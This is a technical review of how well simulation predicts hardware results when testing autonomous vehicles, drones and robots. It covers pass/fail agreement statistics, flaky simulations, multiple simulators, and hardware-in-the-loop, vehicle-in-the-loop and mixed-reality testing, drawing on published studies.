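- **Blue** flew 304 m and then hovered until its battery ran out. Its position estimate had drifted in a featureless corridor, and the resulting errors in its map blocked every route.

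Blue's problem was less likely in the virtual contest, where the simulated sensors were better. Propeller vibration did not affect the simulated motion sensor, so the team could use a localisation method that barely drifted even where the walls had few features. The real drones needed a different method. The simulated drone also accepted only velocity commands, while the real one accepted rotation rates, which allow more precise flying.

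Gazebo made some ground robots look more capable than they were and others less capable. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021) reports that a simulated Husky explored up to 3 km of caves, compared with a record of about 400 m in the earlier physical rounds. The team drove it faster in simulation because nothing could break. Gazebo replaced another robot's tracks with eight wheels, which could hardly climb stairs. The real tracked robots had driven down a staircase, so a team choosing its robots from the simulation alone might have rejected a useful one.

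### Faults found before and during field trials

These teams mostly found software faults in simulation. *Docking and Persistent Operations for a Resident Underwater Vehicle* (2026) describes a laboratory that uses Gazebo to fix such faults before field trials. The laboratory's code has separate parts for control, simulation and the hardware interface. Gazebo can test the control code thoroughly, but an error in the hardware interface will appear only when the vehicle is connected.

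CTU-CRAS-NORLAB found missing software dependencies while packaging its programs for the virtual contest. It also ran dozens of simulations to choose between two path planners. One worked better with the Husky and the other with the tracked robot. Gazebo simulated the tracked robot badly, however, so the choice might have been different for the real robots.

Many faults in the physical rounds involved parts that the simulated robots did not have. A Husky overloaded a power fuse after about 80 m and blocked the tunnel. A tracked robot snapped off its radio relays in a tight turn because the team had left them out of the robot's model. In the final, a ground robot's lidar put false points into a drone's map. Engineers could simulate each of these faults once they knew about it, as Batista and colleagues did with the thrust limit.

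*NeBula* (2021) describes how Team CoSTAR held regular virtual competitions to collect statistics that it could not easily get from real robots. COVID-19 restrictions then cut the team off from its laboratory and robots. In a preliminary run at the final, its robots still found 11 of the 20 objects in 30 minutes, but in other runs the team had problems that *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) attributes to insufficient hardware integration. At one point the robots were exploring the course successfully, but the system was not recording any of the objects.

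## Whether simulated failures occur on hardware, and real failures in simulation

Field trials reveal faults that a simulator missed, but they don't show how often it misses them. To measure that, engineers run the same scenarios in simulation and on hardware and compare the pass/fail results.

### The four possible outcomes

Suppose a team runs 100 scenarios both ways, and each run ends in a pass or a fail.

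| | Pass on hardware | Fail on hardware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass in simulation | 70 | 10 (false confidence) | 80 |
| Fail in simulation | 8 (false alarms) | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The verdicts agree in 82 scenarios, yet the simulation missed 10 of the 22 real failures, or 45%. Agreement is a flattering measure when most scenarios are easy. A worthless simulator that passed everything would still agree with the hardware 78% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

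κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. Here p_e is 0.80 × 0.78 + 0.20 × 0.22 = 0.668, so κ is 0.46, a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Based on the same table, a run that passes in simulation has a 12.5% chance of failing on hardware (10 of 80), and a run that fails in simulation has a 40% chance of passing on hardware (8 of 20).

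Simulated and real outcomes should differ most often in scenarios that the vehicle only just passes or fails. If the simulator's error in the distance between car and obstacle is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 m, a simulated miss by 3 m has about a 0.1% chance of being a real collision, and a miss by 0.5 m has a 31% chance.

### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used simulation to choose tests for a real Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. In the test scenario, the car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian stepped into the road, hesitated and walked on. They built a copy of the test track in the LGSVL simulator and ran 1,294 versions of the scenario, varying when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating,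 and how long the hesitation lasted. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian, which happened in only 2% of the simulated runs.

They then repeated seven of the scenarios on the track with a pedestrian dummy.

| Scenarios chosen in simulation | Smallest simulated distance | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unsafe | 1.9–2.2 m | 8 | 5 |
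| Three safe, but with settings close to unsafe ones | 4.1–5.9 m | 10 | 1 |
| Two safe, with settings surrounded by safe ones | 5.5–6.0 m | 5 | 0 |

Five of the eight runs that simulation had marked unsafe (62.5%) were unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy, and 93.3% of the runs marked safe were safe. The 62.5% figure is very uncertain. Even if the eight runs were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

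In the one case of false confidence, the car stayed 5.85 m away in simulation but came within 1.94 m on the track. The simulated distance looked safe, and was even larger than in one of the two scenarios chosen as robustly safe. Testers could have spotted the risk only by checking nearby settings, where a slightly different delay or hesitation made the simulated car unsafe.

Fremont and colleagues attribute four of the six unsafe track runs to planning, mostly because Apollo switched back and forth between yielding and overtaking. They attribute one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path and one, the collision, to Apollo failing to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. None of the six came from the steering or brakes. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about a driving system's decisions at low speed, but little about vehicle dynamics.

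### What choosing dangerous scenarios does to the rates

Fremont and colleagues needed eight people for half a day to set up the equipment for track tests, and another half-day for about 25 runs. Because track tests take so much time and labor, it makes sense to focus them on scenarios that look dangerous, but doing so distorts some of the resulting rates.

Simulation had flagged five of the six unsafe track runs, or 83%. That figure depends on the mix of tests, because scenarios marked unsafe made up 35% of the track runs but only 2% of the simulated ones. If the track failure rates held for 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios, the 20 marked unsafe would produce about 12 or 13 real failures, and the 980 marked safe would produce about 65, at a rate of one in 15. Simulation would then have flagged only 16% of the real failures.

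That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since ten of the 15 runs marked safe used settings deliberately chosen to be close to failure. If the real failure rate among ordinary scenarios marked safe were 1%, simulation would have found 56% of real failures. This share depends almost entirely on how often scenarios that pass in simulation fail on hardware, and 15 runs are far too few to measure that.

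The 100 scenarios in the first table show the same distortion. If the team repeats all 20 simulated failures on hardware but only 20 of the 80 simulated passes, chosen at random, it can expect 12 real failures in the first group and 2.5 in the second. Simulation then seems to have predicted 83% of the real failures instead of 55%, while measured agreement drops from 82% to 74%. The team can correct both figures by counting each repeated pass four times, because it repeated one pass in four.

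The share of simulated failures that recur on hardware stays at 60% if the team repeats all of them or a random sample, but it changes if the team repeats only the worst failures from an automated search. A search for the smallest distance between car and pedestrian tends to select scenarios in which the simulator makes that distance too small, so its results can include more simulation artefacts than a random sample would.

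### Distorted camera images on a small car

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared many more pairs of tests, using a Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale car that steers by camera. Three neural networks drove the car around an 11 m track and its simulated copy around a matching one. All three could complete 50 laps in normal conditions. The researchers then distorted the camera images during driving, using 19 effects such as blur, noise and fog at five strengths. They ran each of the 285 combinations of network, effect and strength for one lap in simulation and one on the real track.

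Combining their published counts gives roughly the following table. The lower row is approximate because two of their tables differ slightly in the number of simulated passes.

| | Pass on the car | Fail on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Pass in simulation | 61 | 25 |
| Fail in simulation | 18 | 181 |

The simulation and the car gave the same result in about 85% of tests, and the simulation missed only 12% of the real failures. But 29% of the simulated passes were wrong. In the earlier example, the simulation missed a far larger share of the real failures, but a smaller share of its passes were wrong. The results differ mainly because 72% of these tests failed on the car, compared with 22% in the example. Both rates depend on the tests chosen as well as on the simulator.

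Agreement between simulation and hardware also depends on how finely testers grade the result. Stocco and colleagues scored each failure by whether the car recovered and how early in the lap it left the track. On that scale, the simulated and real results matched in only 58% of cases. The failure was worse on the real car in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%.

Some of this disagreement may have causes other than the simulator. Stocco and colleagues trained each network twice, once on simulated images and once on real ones, so the two cars ran the same network design with different weights. They also ran only one lap per combination, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

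The result reversed for adversarial attacks, which are small image changes computed to mislead a network. No attack affected the real car more than the simulated one. Ten of the 32 attacks that made the simulated car fail did not make the real one fail, probably because noise in real images weakened them. Stocco and colleagues conclude that testers can run such attacks in simulation alone. This seems reasonable for a first screening, but the evidence covers only one kind of attack on one track.

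In normal driving, the steering commands in simulation and on the real car were statistically indistinguishable, but the paths differed, so comparing commands alone would have overstated the simulator's accuracy. The real car corrected its course more often and more sharply, which Stocco and colleagues attribute partly to noisier images and partly to a mechanical delay that the simulator left out.

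They also looked for a way to find the wrong passes with fewer track tests. They estimated each network's uncertainty from how much its output varied when parts of it were randomly switched off. Repeating only the more uncertain half of the simulated passes on the real car would have found 21 of the 25 failures with 42 track tests instead of 86. In all four missed cases the car left the track and did not recover, so uncertainty is better for ordering the tests than for deciding which ones to skip.

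Both experiments are old, and the version of Apollo that Fremont and colleagues tested dates from January 2019. Newer experiments, including Buitenweg's lane-following tests and Batista and colleagues' boat trials, still find that simulation can give false confidence. With the controller trained without the thrust limit, the boat failed on the water in at least three of the 14 tests it passed in Gazebo. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) extends the comparison to four modes of testing.

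### Could simulation have caught past faults?

Researchers can also check whether simulation could have revealed faults that developers have already fixed. In *Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (2018), Timperley, Afzal and colleagues examined 228 bug fixes in the ArduPilot autopilot software for multirotors, planes and rovers. They found that most of the bugs were not hard to reproduce in simulation, contrary to what they had expected.

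| Condition for triggering or observing the bug | Bugs out of 228 |
|---|---|
| Physical hardware | 10 |
| Events happening at the same time | 13 |
| Particular surroundings, such as wind | 22 |
| A particular configuration of the software | 81 |

Five of the ten bugs that needed hardware were in code for a specific circuit board, four affected lights and sounds, and one appeared only on boards with little memory. A better physics engine would not have helped with any of them.

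Many of the other bugs could be reproduced with hardly any physics. In one, a missing line of code caused the command to release the parachute to also start a motor test. In another, a drone that twice received the command to arm its motors could not arm them again after disarming. A simulator with badly wrong aerodynamics would reproduce both. Timperley and colleagues also cite a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues of 33 bugs in academic software for outdoor robot navigation, many of which could be reproduced in a low-fidelity simulation.

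These counts probably overstate how much simulation can catch. Timperley and colleagues mostly judged reproducibility by reading the code changes, and often could not tell whether developers had first found a bug in flight or in simulation. Any bug first found in simulation is reproducible there by definition. Their sample also consists of coding mistakes, so it leaves out problems such as a gain that is too high for a real motor's lag. Developers may correct that by changing a setting on one vehicle, which leaves no bug fix to count.

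Reproducing a fault is also easier than finding it. More than a third of the ArduPilot bugs appeared only in certain configurations, so a team that simulated only the default settings would have missed them. Timperley and colleagues give the example of the ExoMars lander, which crashed in 2016 at a cost of about $350 million. Investigators recreated the failure in simulation only after the crash.

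*The virtual lands of Oz* (2020) compares the faults that simulation and field tests found in the software of Oz, a weeding robot made by the French company Naïo. Researchers generated 80 random crop fields in a simulator based on Gazebo and ran the robot five times in each. The field faults came from five of Naïo's test sessions.

| Fault | Field tests | Gazebo tests |
|---|---|---|
| U-turns that end in the wrong row or at a bad angle | Found | Found |
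| Poor reaction to losing sight of the crop row | Found | Found |
| Poor alignment at the start of a row | Found | Found after researchers added a check |
| U-turns that need more room than the field allows | Missed | Found |
| Seeing one marker stake as two | Found | Missed |
| Skidding, which corrupts the position estimate | Found | Missed |
| Stopping late after an error | Did not occur | False alarm |
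| Driving too fast downhill | Did not occur | False alarm |

Gazebo revealed three of the five faults found in the field, including the U-turn problem that caused most of the field failures. It also revealed one real fault that the field tests had missed. Naïo's quick checks before the field tests had not caught the U-turn problem, although random simulated fields exposed it easily. The company eventually rewrote the whole function.

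The two faults that Gazebo missed correspond to the perception gap and the actuation gap. The simulated camera images were too crisp to produce double stakes, and the simulated wheels did not skid realistically. Of the two false alarms, one occurred because the physics model had no engine braking, and the other came from a bug in the simulation scripts.

### When the same simulation gives different results

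The Oz study tested the robot five times in each field because the verdict sometimes varied between runs. The robot passed all five runs in 32 fields, failed all five in 25 and had mixed results in the other 23 (29%), which software testers would call flaky tests.

In principle, a simulation should repeat exactly if it starts from the same state and uses the same random numbers. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists Gazebo and CARLA among the simulators designed for such controlled conditions, and names physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency (several programs running at once) as causes of variation. If the computer briefly delays the controller, a steering command can arrive one time step later than in the previous run. The car is then in a slightly different position when the next command arrives, and near a stake or a pedestrian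 that difference can change whether the test passes.

Engineers can prevent this by making the simulator wait for each command. Waiting also removes the effect of the controller's computing time, so they have to add a realistic delay.

Results vary between identical runs much more in some set-ups than in others. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation in CARLA, and recommends measuring how far the paths of vehicles and pedestrians deviate between runs to find the conditions in which the variation is tolerable. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and excluded them from its dataset. This makes the data cleaner, but a flaky test may mean the controller is close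 to failing. Fremont and colleagues suggest that high variation can mean the driving software is too sensitive.

*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) examines how this variation affects automated searches for failures, and whether machine learning can identify flaky tests with fewer reruns. Searches are vulnerable because they run so many tests. If 1,000 scenarios each have a 1% chance of failing at random, a search will report about ten failures, few of which will recur when rerun.

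Flakiness can look like a reality gap. As Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, it complicates the measurement of the gap but is not itself part of it. Suppose a scenario fails with probability p in simulation and q on hardware. One run of each gives different verdicts with probability

D_sh = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

Two simulated runs differ with probability D_ss = 2p(1 − p), and two hardware runs with probability D_hh = 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two leaves only the gap:

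D_sh − (D_ss + D_hh)/2 = (p − q)².

If a scenario fails in 20% of simulated runs and 60% of hardware runs, one simulated run and one hardware run will disagree 56% of the time. Two simulated runs disagree 32% of the time and two hardware runs 48%, so run-to-run variation accounts for the average of these, 40 percentage points. The remaining 16 points come from the difference between the two failure rates, 0.4, squared.

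In the Oz tests, two simulated runs in the same field gave different verdicts 13% of the time on average. So even a real robot that behaved exactly like the simulated one would match a single Gazebo run only 87% of the time. An agreement of 82%, as in the first table, would be close to the best possible result for a system that varies this much between runs.

In the track tests with the pedestrian dummy, the simulated and real verdicts for the two scenarios marked unsafe differed in three of eight runs (38%). Verdicts differed more often between track runs of the same scenario, in seven of the 12 possible pairs (58%), perhaps partly because an operator started the dummy by hand.

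Fremont and colleagues removed some of this variation by measuring what the dummy did in four track runs and simulating each run five times. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the largest mismatch in position or timing, counting a shift of 1 m or 1 second as 1. The simulated paths differed from each other by 1.1 to 3.7 on average, and from the real path by 5.1 to 10.9. Variation between runs therefore explains only some of the mismatch. Part of the rest came from the simulated car turning more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope badly.

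### Whether two simulators are better than one

The same software can also produce different results in different simulators. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) used two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to test a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. They kept the scene as simple as possible, with one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right. An automated search varied the speeds of the car and pedestrian, and the pedestrian's starting position and direction, to find collisions and near misses.

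The search found dangerous scenarios in both simulators, but replaying them in the other simulator produced notable differences in the warnings and in how the car and pedestrian moved. The only diagnosis that held in both simulators was that the system was likely to fail when the car drove faster than 72 km/h. A team using only one simulator would also have drawn other conclusions about the failures that the second simulator did not support. Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators, but they had no real car for comparison, so they could not tell which of the two was right.

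*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) builds on the expectation that a verdict is more reliable when two simulators agree on it. The figures in the first table show how much this could help if the second simulator has the same error rates as the first and errs independently.

| Evidence | Chance that the vehicle fails on hardware |
|---|---|
| One simulated pass | 12.5% |
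| Two simulated passes | 7% |
| One simulated failure | 60% |
| Two simulated failures | 89% |

Requiring two independent simulators to agree would remove most false alarms but only about half of the false confidence. A second simulator that always made the same errors as the first would add no information.

Real simulators probably fall somewhere in between, but little hardware evidence shows where. In *Two is Better Than One* (2023), two simulators together predicted failures better than either did alone, but those failures occurred in a third simulator, a digital twin of a small car. Buitenweg's thesis used a real robot, but the second simulator was useful mainly because its results differed from those of the first, in which nearly every controller passed.

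Simulators are especially likely to share errors in vehicle control, because many leave out the same effects by default. If two simulators both lack steering lag, adding the car's measured lag to one of them would be a better check than running the same test in a third.

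## Tests that mix real hardware with simulated parts

Engineers can improve a simulator's steering model by adding the car's measured steering lag, or they can use the real steering in the test and simulate only the rest. Each real part removes the errors of the model it replaces, but the simulation must then run in real time because the hardware can't be slowed down to match it.

| Test | Real parts | Simulated parts | Errors it can remove | Timing it needs |
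|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Controller's computer, sometimes an actuator | Car, tyres, road and sensor data | Wrong computing and message delays, plus errors in the model of any actuator on the bench | Every simulation step finishes on time |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Whole car | Most or all sensor data | Most of the actuation gap | The simulated view matches the car's current position |
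| Mixed-reality | Whole car and its sensors | Inserted objects | Most of the actuation and perception gaps | Inserted objects line up with each sensor reading |

### A real controller with a simulated car

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the simulator computes the car's motion and sends it to the real controller in place of sensor readings. The controller returns a command, which the simulator applies in its next steps. The simulator has to compute each step in less time than the step represents. Sagmeister and colleagues simulated their racing car in steps of 0.8 ms, which took about 0.15 ms each to compute on average, leaving a wide margin for slow steps.

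The bench can also include an actuator. In *Safety-Aware Bayesian Inference of Personalized Lane Keeping Controllers with Hardware-in-the-Loop Validation* (2026), CarMaker simulates the car and road on a real-time computer, while a lane-keeping controller turns a physical steering wheel in place of the driver. The wheel and the computer communicate over a CAN bus, the type of network that links a car's electronic units. This setup tests whether a physical wheel can follow the controller's commands, but the wheel belongs to a driving simulator, so its lag may differ from that of a real car's steering.

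*Vehicle Drift Emergence* (2026) tested a controller that learns over successive laps to drive at the limit of grip. One computer simulated the car in 5 ms steps, and another ran the controller and sent a command every 50 ms. If a command arrived late, the simulated car kept using the previous one. The controller first sustained a drift on lap 10, both in this two-computer setup and in an ordinary desktop simulation. The longest drift on that lap lasted 0.35 seconds in the two-computer setup and 0.30 seconds in the desktop simulation.

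This is good evidence that the controller can cope with a real network and a fixed deadline. The tests provide no evidence about how it would perform with real tyres, because both used the same tyre model and gave the controller the exact friction coefficient, 0.6.

### A real car in a simulated world

*Closed-Loop Hybrid Digital Twin Platform for Connected and Automated Vehicle Validation* (Quan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how data moves through a vehicle-in-the-loop test. The real car measures its position, heading, speed and yaw rate and sends them by radio to a workstation, normally ten times a second. On the workstation, a "shadow" car in CARLA copies the real car's motion among simulated traffic. Driving software or a remote driver reacts to the simulated scene, and the workstation sends the resulting commands back to the real car's steering, motor and brakes.

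CARLA draws about 60 images a second, but messages arrive only every 0.1 seconds. If the shadow car moved only when a message arrived, it would jump 1.5 m each time at a speed of 15 m/s. Quan and colleagues fill the gaps by assuming that speed and yaw rate stay constant until the next message, and they compensate for a transmission delay of up to 50 ms. The assumption of constant motion is least accurate in sudden manoeuvres. If the car starts braking at 6 m/s² just after sending a message, a prediction 0.15 seconds ahead puts the shadow car about 7 cm too far forward.

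In one arrangement, the real car leads and the simulator copies its motion. If the simulated car led instead, it could change speed or direction more abruptly than the real car could.

The simulator can still fall behind real time. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) reports that brief slowdowns in its CARLA-based system change the simulated moment at which each message from the car arrives, so repeated runs of the same test may differ. Reports on a test rig should therefore include the 95th and 99th percentiles of its delay, as Maghsoumi and Fallah recommend for racing software.

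The car can drive on a track or stand on a test bench. *From Code to Road* (2026) lists smaller space requirements and better reproducibility among the advantages of a bench. However, a car on ordinary rollers does not corner, so its tyres produce none of the sideways forces that matter in a swerve. A track test removes the actuation gap only for the surface under the wheels, because simulated rain does not make the real track slippery.

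### One small car in four kinds of test

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco compared software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed-reality and fully real tests in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They used a small Donkey Car with a camera and a depth sensor, and ran 311 tests: 126 of complete driving systems, 95 of the car's response to commands and 90 of its sensor data.

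One of the two driving systems was modular. It located obstacles by grouping nearby points in the depth data, planned a path around them and followed it with pure pursuit. The other was an end-to-end neural network trained on nearly 180,000 camera images from real laps, including mirrored copies.

In the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, both systems received only simulated sensor data. In the mixed-reality tests, software pasted simulated objects into the real camera images. For the depth sensor, the software compared the real and simulated distances at each pixel and kept the shorter one, so that a virtual obstacle hid whatever was behind it. A motion-capture system tracked the car 100 times a second. The sensors delivered 20 readings a second, which gave the driving software 50 ms to process each one, and it needed 15 to 20 ms. The driving software ran on the same workstation in every test, which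 made the comparison fairer but left the car's own computer untested.

On an easy course, every run succeeded. A harder course had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. A third course was in an unfamiliar room.

| Course and driving system | Failures in simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed-reality | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard course, modular | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
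| Hard course, end-to-end | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Unfamiliar room, modular | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room, end-to-end | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

On the hard course, the same simulator missed failures of the modular system and raised false alarms about the end-to-end one. Using a real car did not correct the false alarms, because the network still received simulated images. Simulated images of obstacles had a structural similarity to real ones of 0.21, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.93 for mixed images. The false alarms also depended on how the network was trained. A network trained on simulated images might have done well in simulation and failed on the car.

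The end-to-end system failed three times in the unfamiliar room, and the simulation reproduced none of these failures. The researchers suggest that the simulator did not capture the effect of a new background because its visuals never changed.

The samples are small. If the modular system's true failure rate were the same in simulation and on the car, a split as uneven as 0 and 4 out of 8 would still occur about 8% of the time. For the end-to-end system's split of 5 and 0 out of 5, the probability is below 1%. The difference between the two vehicle-in-the-loop failures and the four real ones is not statistically significant, but they happened in different places. The vehicle-in-the-loop collision involved the other obstacle, while the mixed-reality collisions happened at the same place as the real ones.

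Mixed reality has its own errors. With a single virtual obstacle straight ahead, the depth data were off by 3 cm at 40 cm and 12 cm at 160 cm. Alignment is harder on a fast car that is turning. If software draws an obstacle using a position that is 50 ms old while the car turns at 20 degrees per second, an obstacle 20 m away appears about 35 cm too far to one side.

### Replaying the commands

The researchers measured the actuation gap separately by recording commands from the real car and replaying them in simulation with the same timing. The simulated values below are calculated from the differences they published.

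| Measure | Real car | Simulated car |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of left turns | 1.79 m | 0.98 m |
| Radius of right turns | 1.14 m | 0.98 m |
| Distance covered with fixed throttle | 2.87 m | 3.74 m |
| Average speed with fixed throttle | 0.61 m/s | 0.18 m/s |
| Speed when braking began | 0.43 m/s | 0.29 m/s |
| Braking distance | 18 cm | 16 cm |

The simulated car turned equally tightly in both directions, but the real car made much wider turns to the left than to the right. The simulated car's left-turn radius was therefore 45% too small. The researchers suspect that the simulator was calibrated on right turns.

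The two throttle results contradict each other, since the simulated car cannot have gone 30% further in the same time at a 70% lower average speed. Each run lasted three seconds, so the distances imply average speeds of 0.96 m/s for the real car and 1.25 m/s for the simulated one. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The published averages may include time when the car was stationary, or one of the differences may have the wrong sign. The replay therefore shows that the throttle responses differed, but not whether the simulated car was too fast or too slow.

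The braking distances were similar, but the simulated car was going more slowly when it began to brake. With brakes as strong as the real car's, it would have stopped in about 8 cm. If the published speeds are correct, its brakes were only about half as strong, and its lower speed offset most of the effect on braking distance.

In the vehicle-in-the-loop replay, the error in turning radius was zero and the average error in distance was 1 cm. This accuracy comes largely from the test design, because a real car supplies the motion in both tests. It confirms that the tracking and the data link work but does not test the quality of any vehicle model. The braking distance, however, was 5 cm too long, a larger error than the simulated car's 2 cm. An extra delay of about 0.12 seconds would explain it.

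### Why the paths matched anyway

The study's most useful comparison separates perception from control. On the hard course, the researchers gave the modular system the obstacles' true positions instead of making it detect them from depth data. The system then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones, so poor perception had caused its real-world failures when it relied on depth data.

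The simulated and real paths also became much more alike, with the Fréchet distance between them falling from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. This distance is the largest gap between two points that move forward along the two paths, one on each, while staying as close together as possible. Some of the drop may be due to the absence of crashes, because a run that ends early cannot match the rest of a complete path.

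Still, 0.25 m is a small difference for two cars whose left turns differ so much. If both cars started a left turn with the same fixed steering command, their headings would differ by 26 degrees after only 1 m. Pure pursuit prevents this by recalculating the steering from the car's measured position. On a steady bend of radius R, with a target point a distance L ahead, a car that turns g times as sharply as the controller expects settles inside the path by about

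e = (L²/2R)(1 − 1/g).

On left turns, the simulated car turned about 1.8 times as sharply as the real one (1.79/0.98). If the controller's formula suits the real car, a simulated car steering toward a target 0.5 m ahead would run only about 3 cm inside a bend of 2 m radius.

The car's low speed also helped. At roughly 1 m/s, it moved about 5 cm between commands and had time to correct its errors. Taking a bend of 1 m radius at that speed requires a lateral acceleration of 1 m/s², about a sixth of what tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.6 can supply.

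In separate tests where the car followed fixed waypoints, the simulated and real paths differed by 7 to 13 cm on most routes but by 38 cm on sharp turns. On those turns, the real car had probably reached its steering limit, so feedback could no longer help, while the simulated car could turn more tightly.

The same thing would happen at the limit of grip. A car that takes a bend of 50 m radius at 22 m/s needs a lateral acceleration of 9.7 m/s². With a simulated friction coefficient of 1.0, it just stays on its path. If the real coefficient is 0.9, the car cannot take a bend tighter than about 55 m radius at that speed, and no steering correction will keep it on course. The close match on the small car is therefore evidence only about gentle driving.

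Even for gentle driving, 0.25 m may not be small relative to the car. If this Donkey Car has the same 1:16 scale as the one in the earlier tests with distorted images, the difference corresponds to 4 m for a full-size car, more than the width of a lane.

### Virtual pedestrians in front of a full-size car

In *Sim-on-Wheels*, Shen, Chandaka and colleagues (2023) ran mixed-reality tests on a Polaris GEM e2, a two-seat electric car with a top speed of 25 mph (40 km/h). An onboard computer used precise satellite positioning to place virtual people and objects in the camera images, matched their lighting and shadows to the weather and time of day, and hid any parts behind real objects. The software counted a collision if the outlines of the car and a virtual object overlapped. Because the pedestrians were virtual, the team could test a car that might hit one without endangering anyone.

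They ran 40 variations of four dangerous situations with a modular system and with a neural network trained to imitate human braking.

| Situation | Modular system: collisions | Imitation network: collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 0% | 33% |
| Another road user running a red light | 0% | 33% |
| Pedestrian crossing unexpectedly | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| The same, with the pedestrian hidden at first | 96% | 58% |

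A human driver watching the altered images on a screen had collisions in 8% of the runs that included a hidden pedestrian, so the situation was difficult but a collision was usually avoidable.

The imitation network often braked late on the car, though it had rarely done so when Shen and colleagues tested it on recorded data. They suggest that the delay on the car differed from the delay in training. The test equipment may have contributed, because inserting the objects took 72 ms with this network and 98 ms with the modular system. These times increased the delay by about 23% and 28%, respectively, over the same systems without inserted objects. Shen and colleagues report an increase of 18–21%, but those percentages are shares of the total delay.

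Delay also mattered much more than braking force in these tests. At the modular system's target speed of 2 m/s, a car braking at 6 m/s² stops in 33 cm, but it travelled 91 cm during the total delay of 455 ms from camera to command. The main advantage of using a real car is that its tyres and brakes respond realistically in an emergency, but tests at this speed made little use of that advantage.

To check the method itself, Shen and colleagues replaced some real obstacles with virtual copies in the same positions. The modular system stopped without hitting either the real or the virtual obstacles, but its end position differed by 1.09 m on average. At 2 m/s, the extra delay can explain only about 20 cm of that difference. If the car misses a virtual pedestrian by half a metre, that is therefore weak evidence that it would miss a real one.

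### Reliability scores from a Hyundai Kona

AD-VILS, a Korean vehicle-in-the-loop platform, has a procedure for deciding whether its results can replace track tests. *XILS Credibility Assessment and Scenario Representativeness Methodology Based on Geometric Similarity Analysis* (2025) extends that procedure and applies it to a Hyundai Kona. The car drove six scenarios, such as changing lanes and following another car around a bend, at three speeds each. The researchers ran each scenario five times as a physical test, with a real second car where needed, and five times in the loop, with a virtual road and a virtual second car.

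They scored the similarity of every pair of runs by combining correlation, point-by-point error, and differences in size and timing. Two indices then compare the average scores:

correlation index = S_vr/S_rr × 100%, and applicability index = S_vv/S_rr × 100%,

where S_vr is the similarity between in-the-loop and real runs, S_rr the similarity among real runs, and S_vv the similarity among in-the-loop runs.

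For following another car around a bend at 80 km/h, the similarity between in-the-loop and real runs (S_vr) was 0.676, and the similarity among real runs (S_rr) was 0.806. Dividing S_vr by S_rr gives a correlation index of about 84%. The division allows for variation between real runs, but it also raises the index when track tests are inconsistent. If the real runs had matched each other at only 0.70, the same in-the-loop results would have scored 97%.

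The applicability index was above 100% in every scenario, which means only that the in-the-loop runs were more repeatable than the real tests. The researchers take this as evidence that the platform is reliable enough to replace real tests, but a rig that gave the same wrong result every time would also score above 100%.

In an earlier study of the platform, lateral acceleration had a correlation index of 71.8%, below the pass mark of 76.3%. In the new study it reached 88.25%, mainly because software, rather than a person, now triggered events such as lane changes. Much of the original mismatch evidently came from the test procedure rather than the simulation.

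The correlation index fell as speed rose in every scenario. For a simple lane change, it dropped from 95.8% at 30 km/h to 92.5% at 70 km/h. When both cars changed lanes together, it dropped from 89.5% at 60 km/h to 82.8% at 100 km/h. The researchers still conclude that testing one speed per scenario is enough, because all the speeds passed and the scores formed similar patterns. A team that tests only one speed should choose the highest, where the correlation is lowest.

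### Which tests are worth the cost

A proving-ground platform such as AD-VILS needs no roller bench, and its virtual traffic replaces a second instrumented car. It still needs a track and a fully equipped vehicle, and every test runs in real time. Sim-on-Wheels also required a safety driver and a lookout. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024) calls vehicle-in-the-loop testing the most expensive and time-consuming of the three kinds of simulation it used. In the cheapest kind, the simulated car followed a fixed path to test perception alone, and the simulation could run faster than real time.

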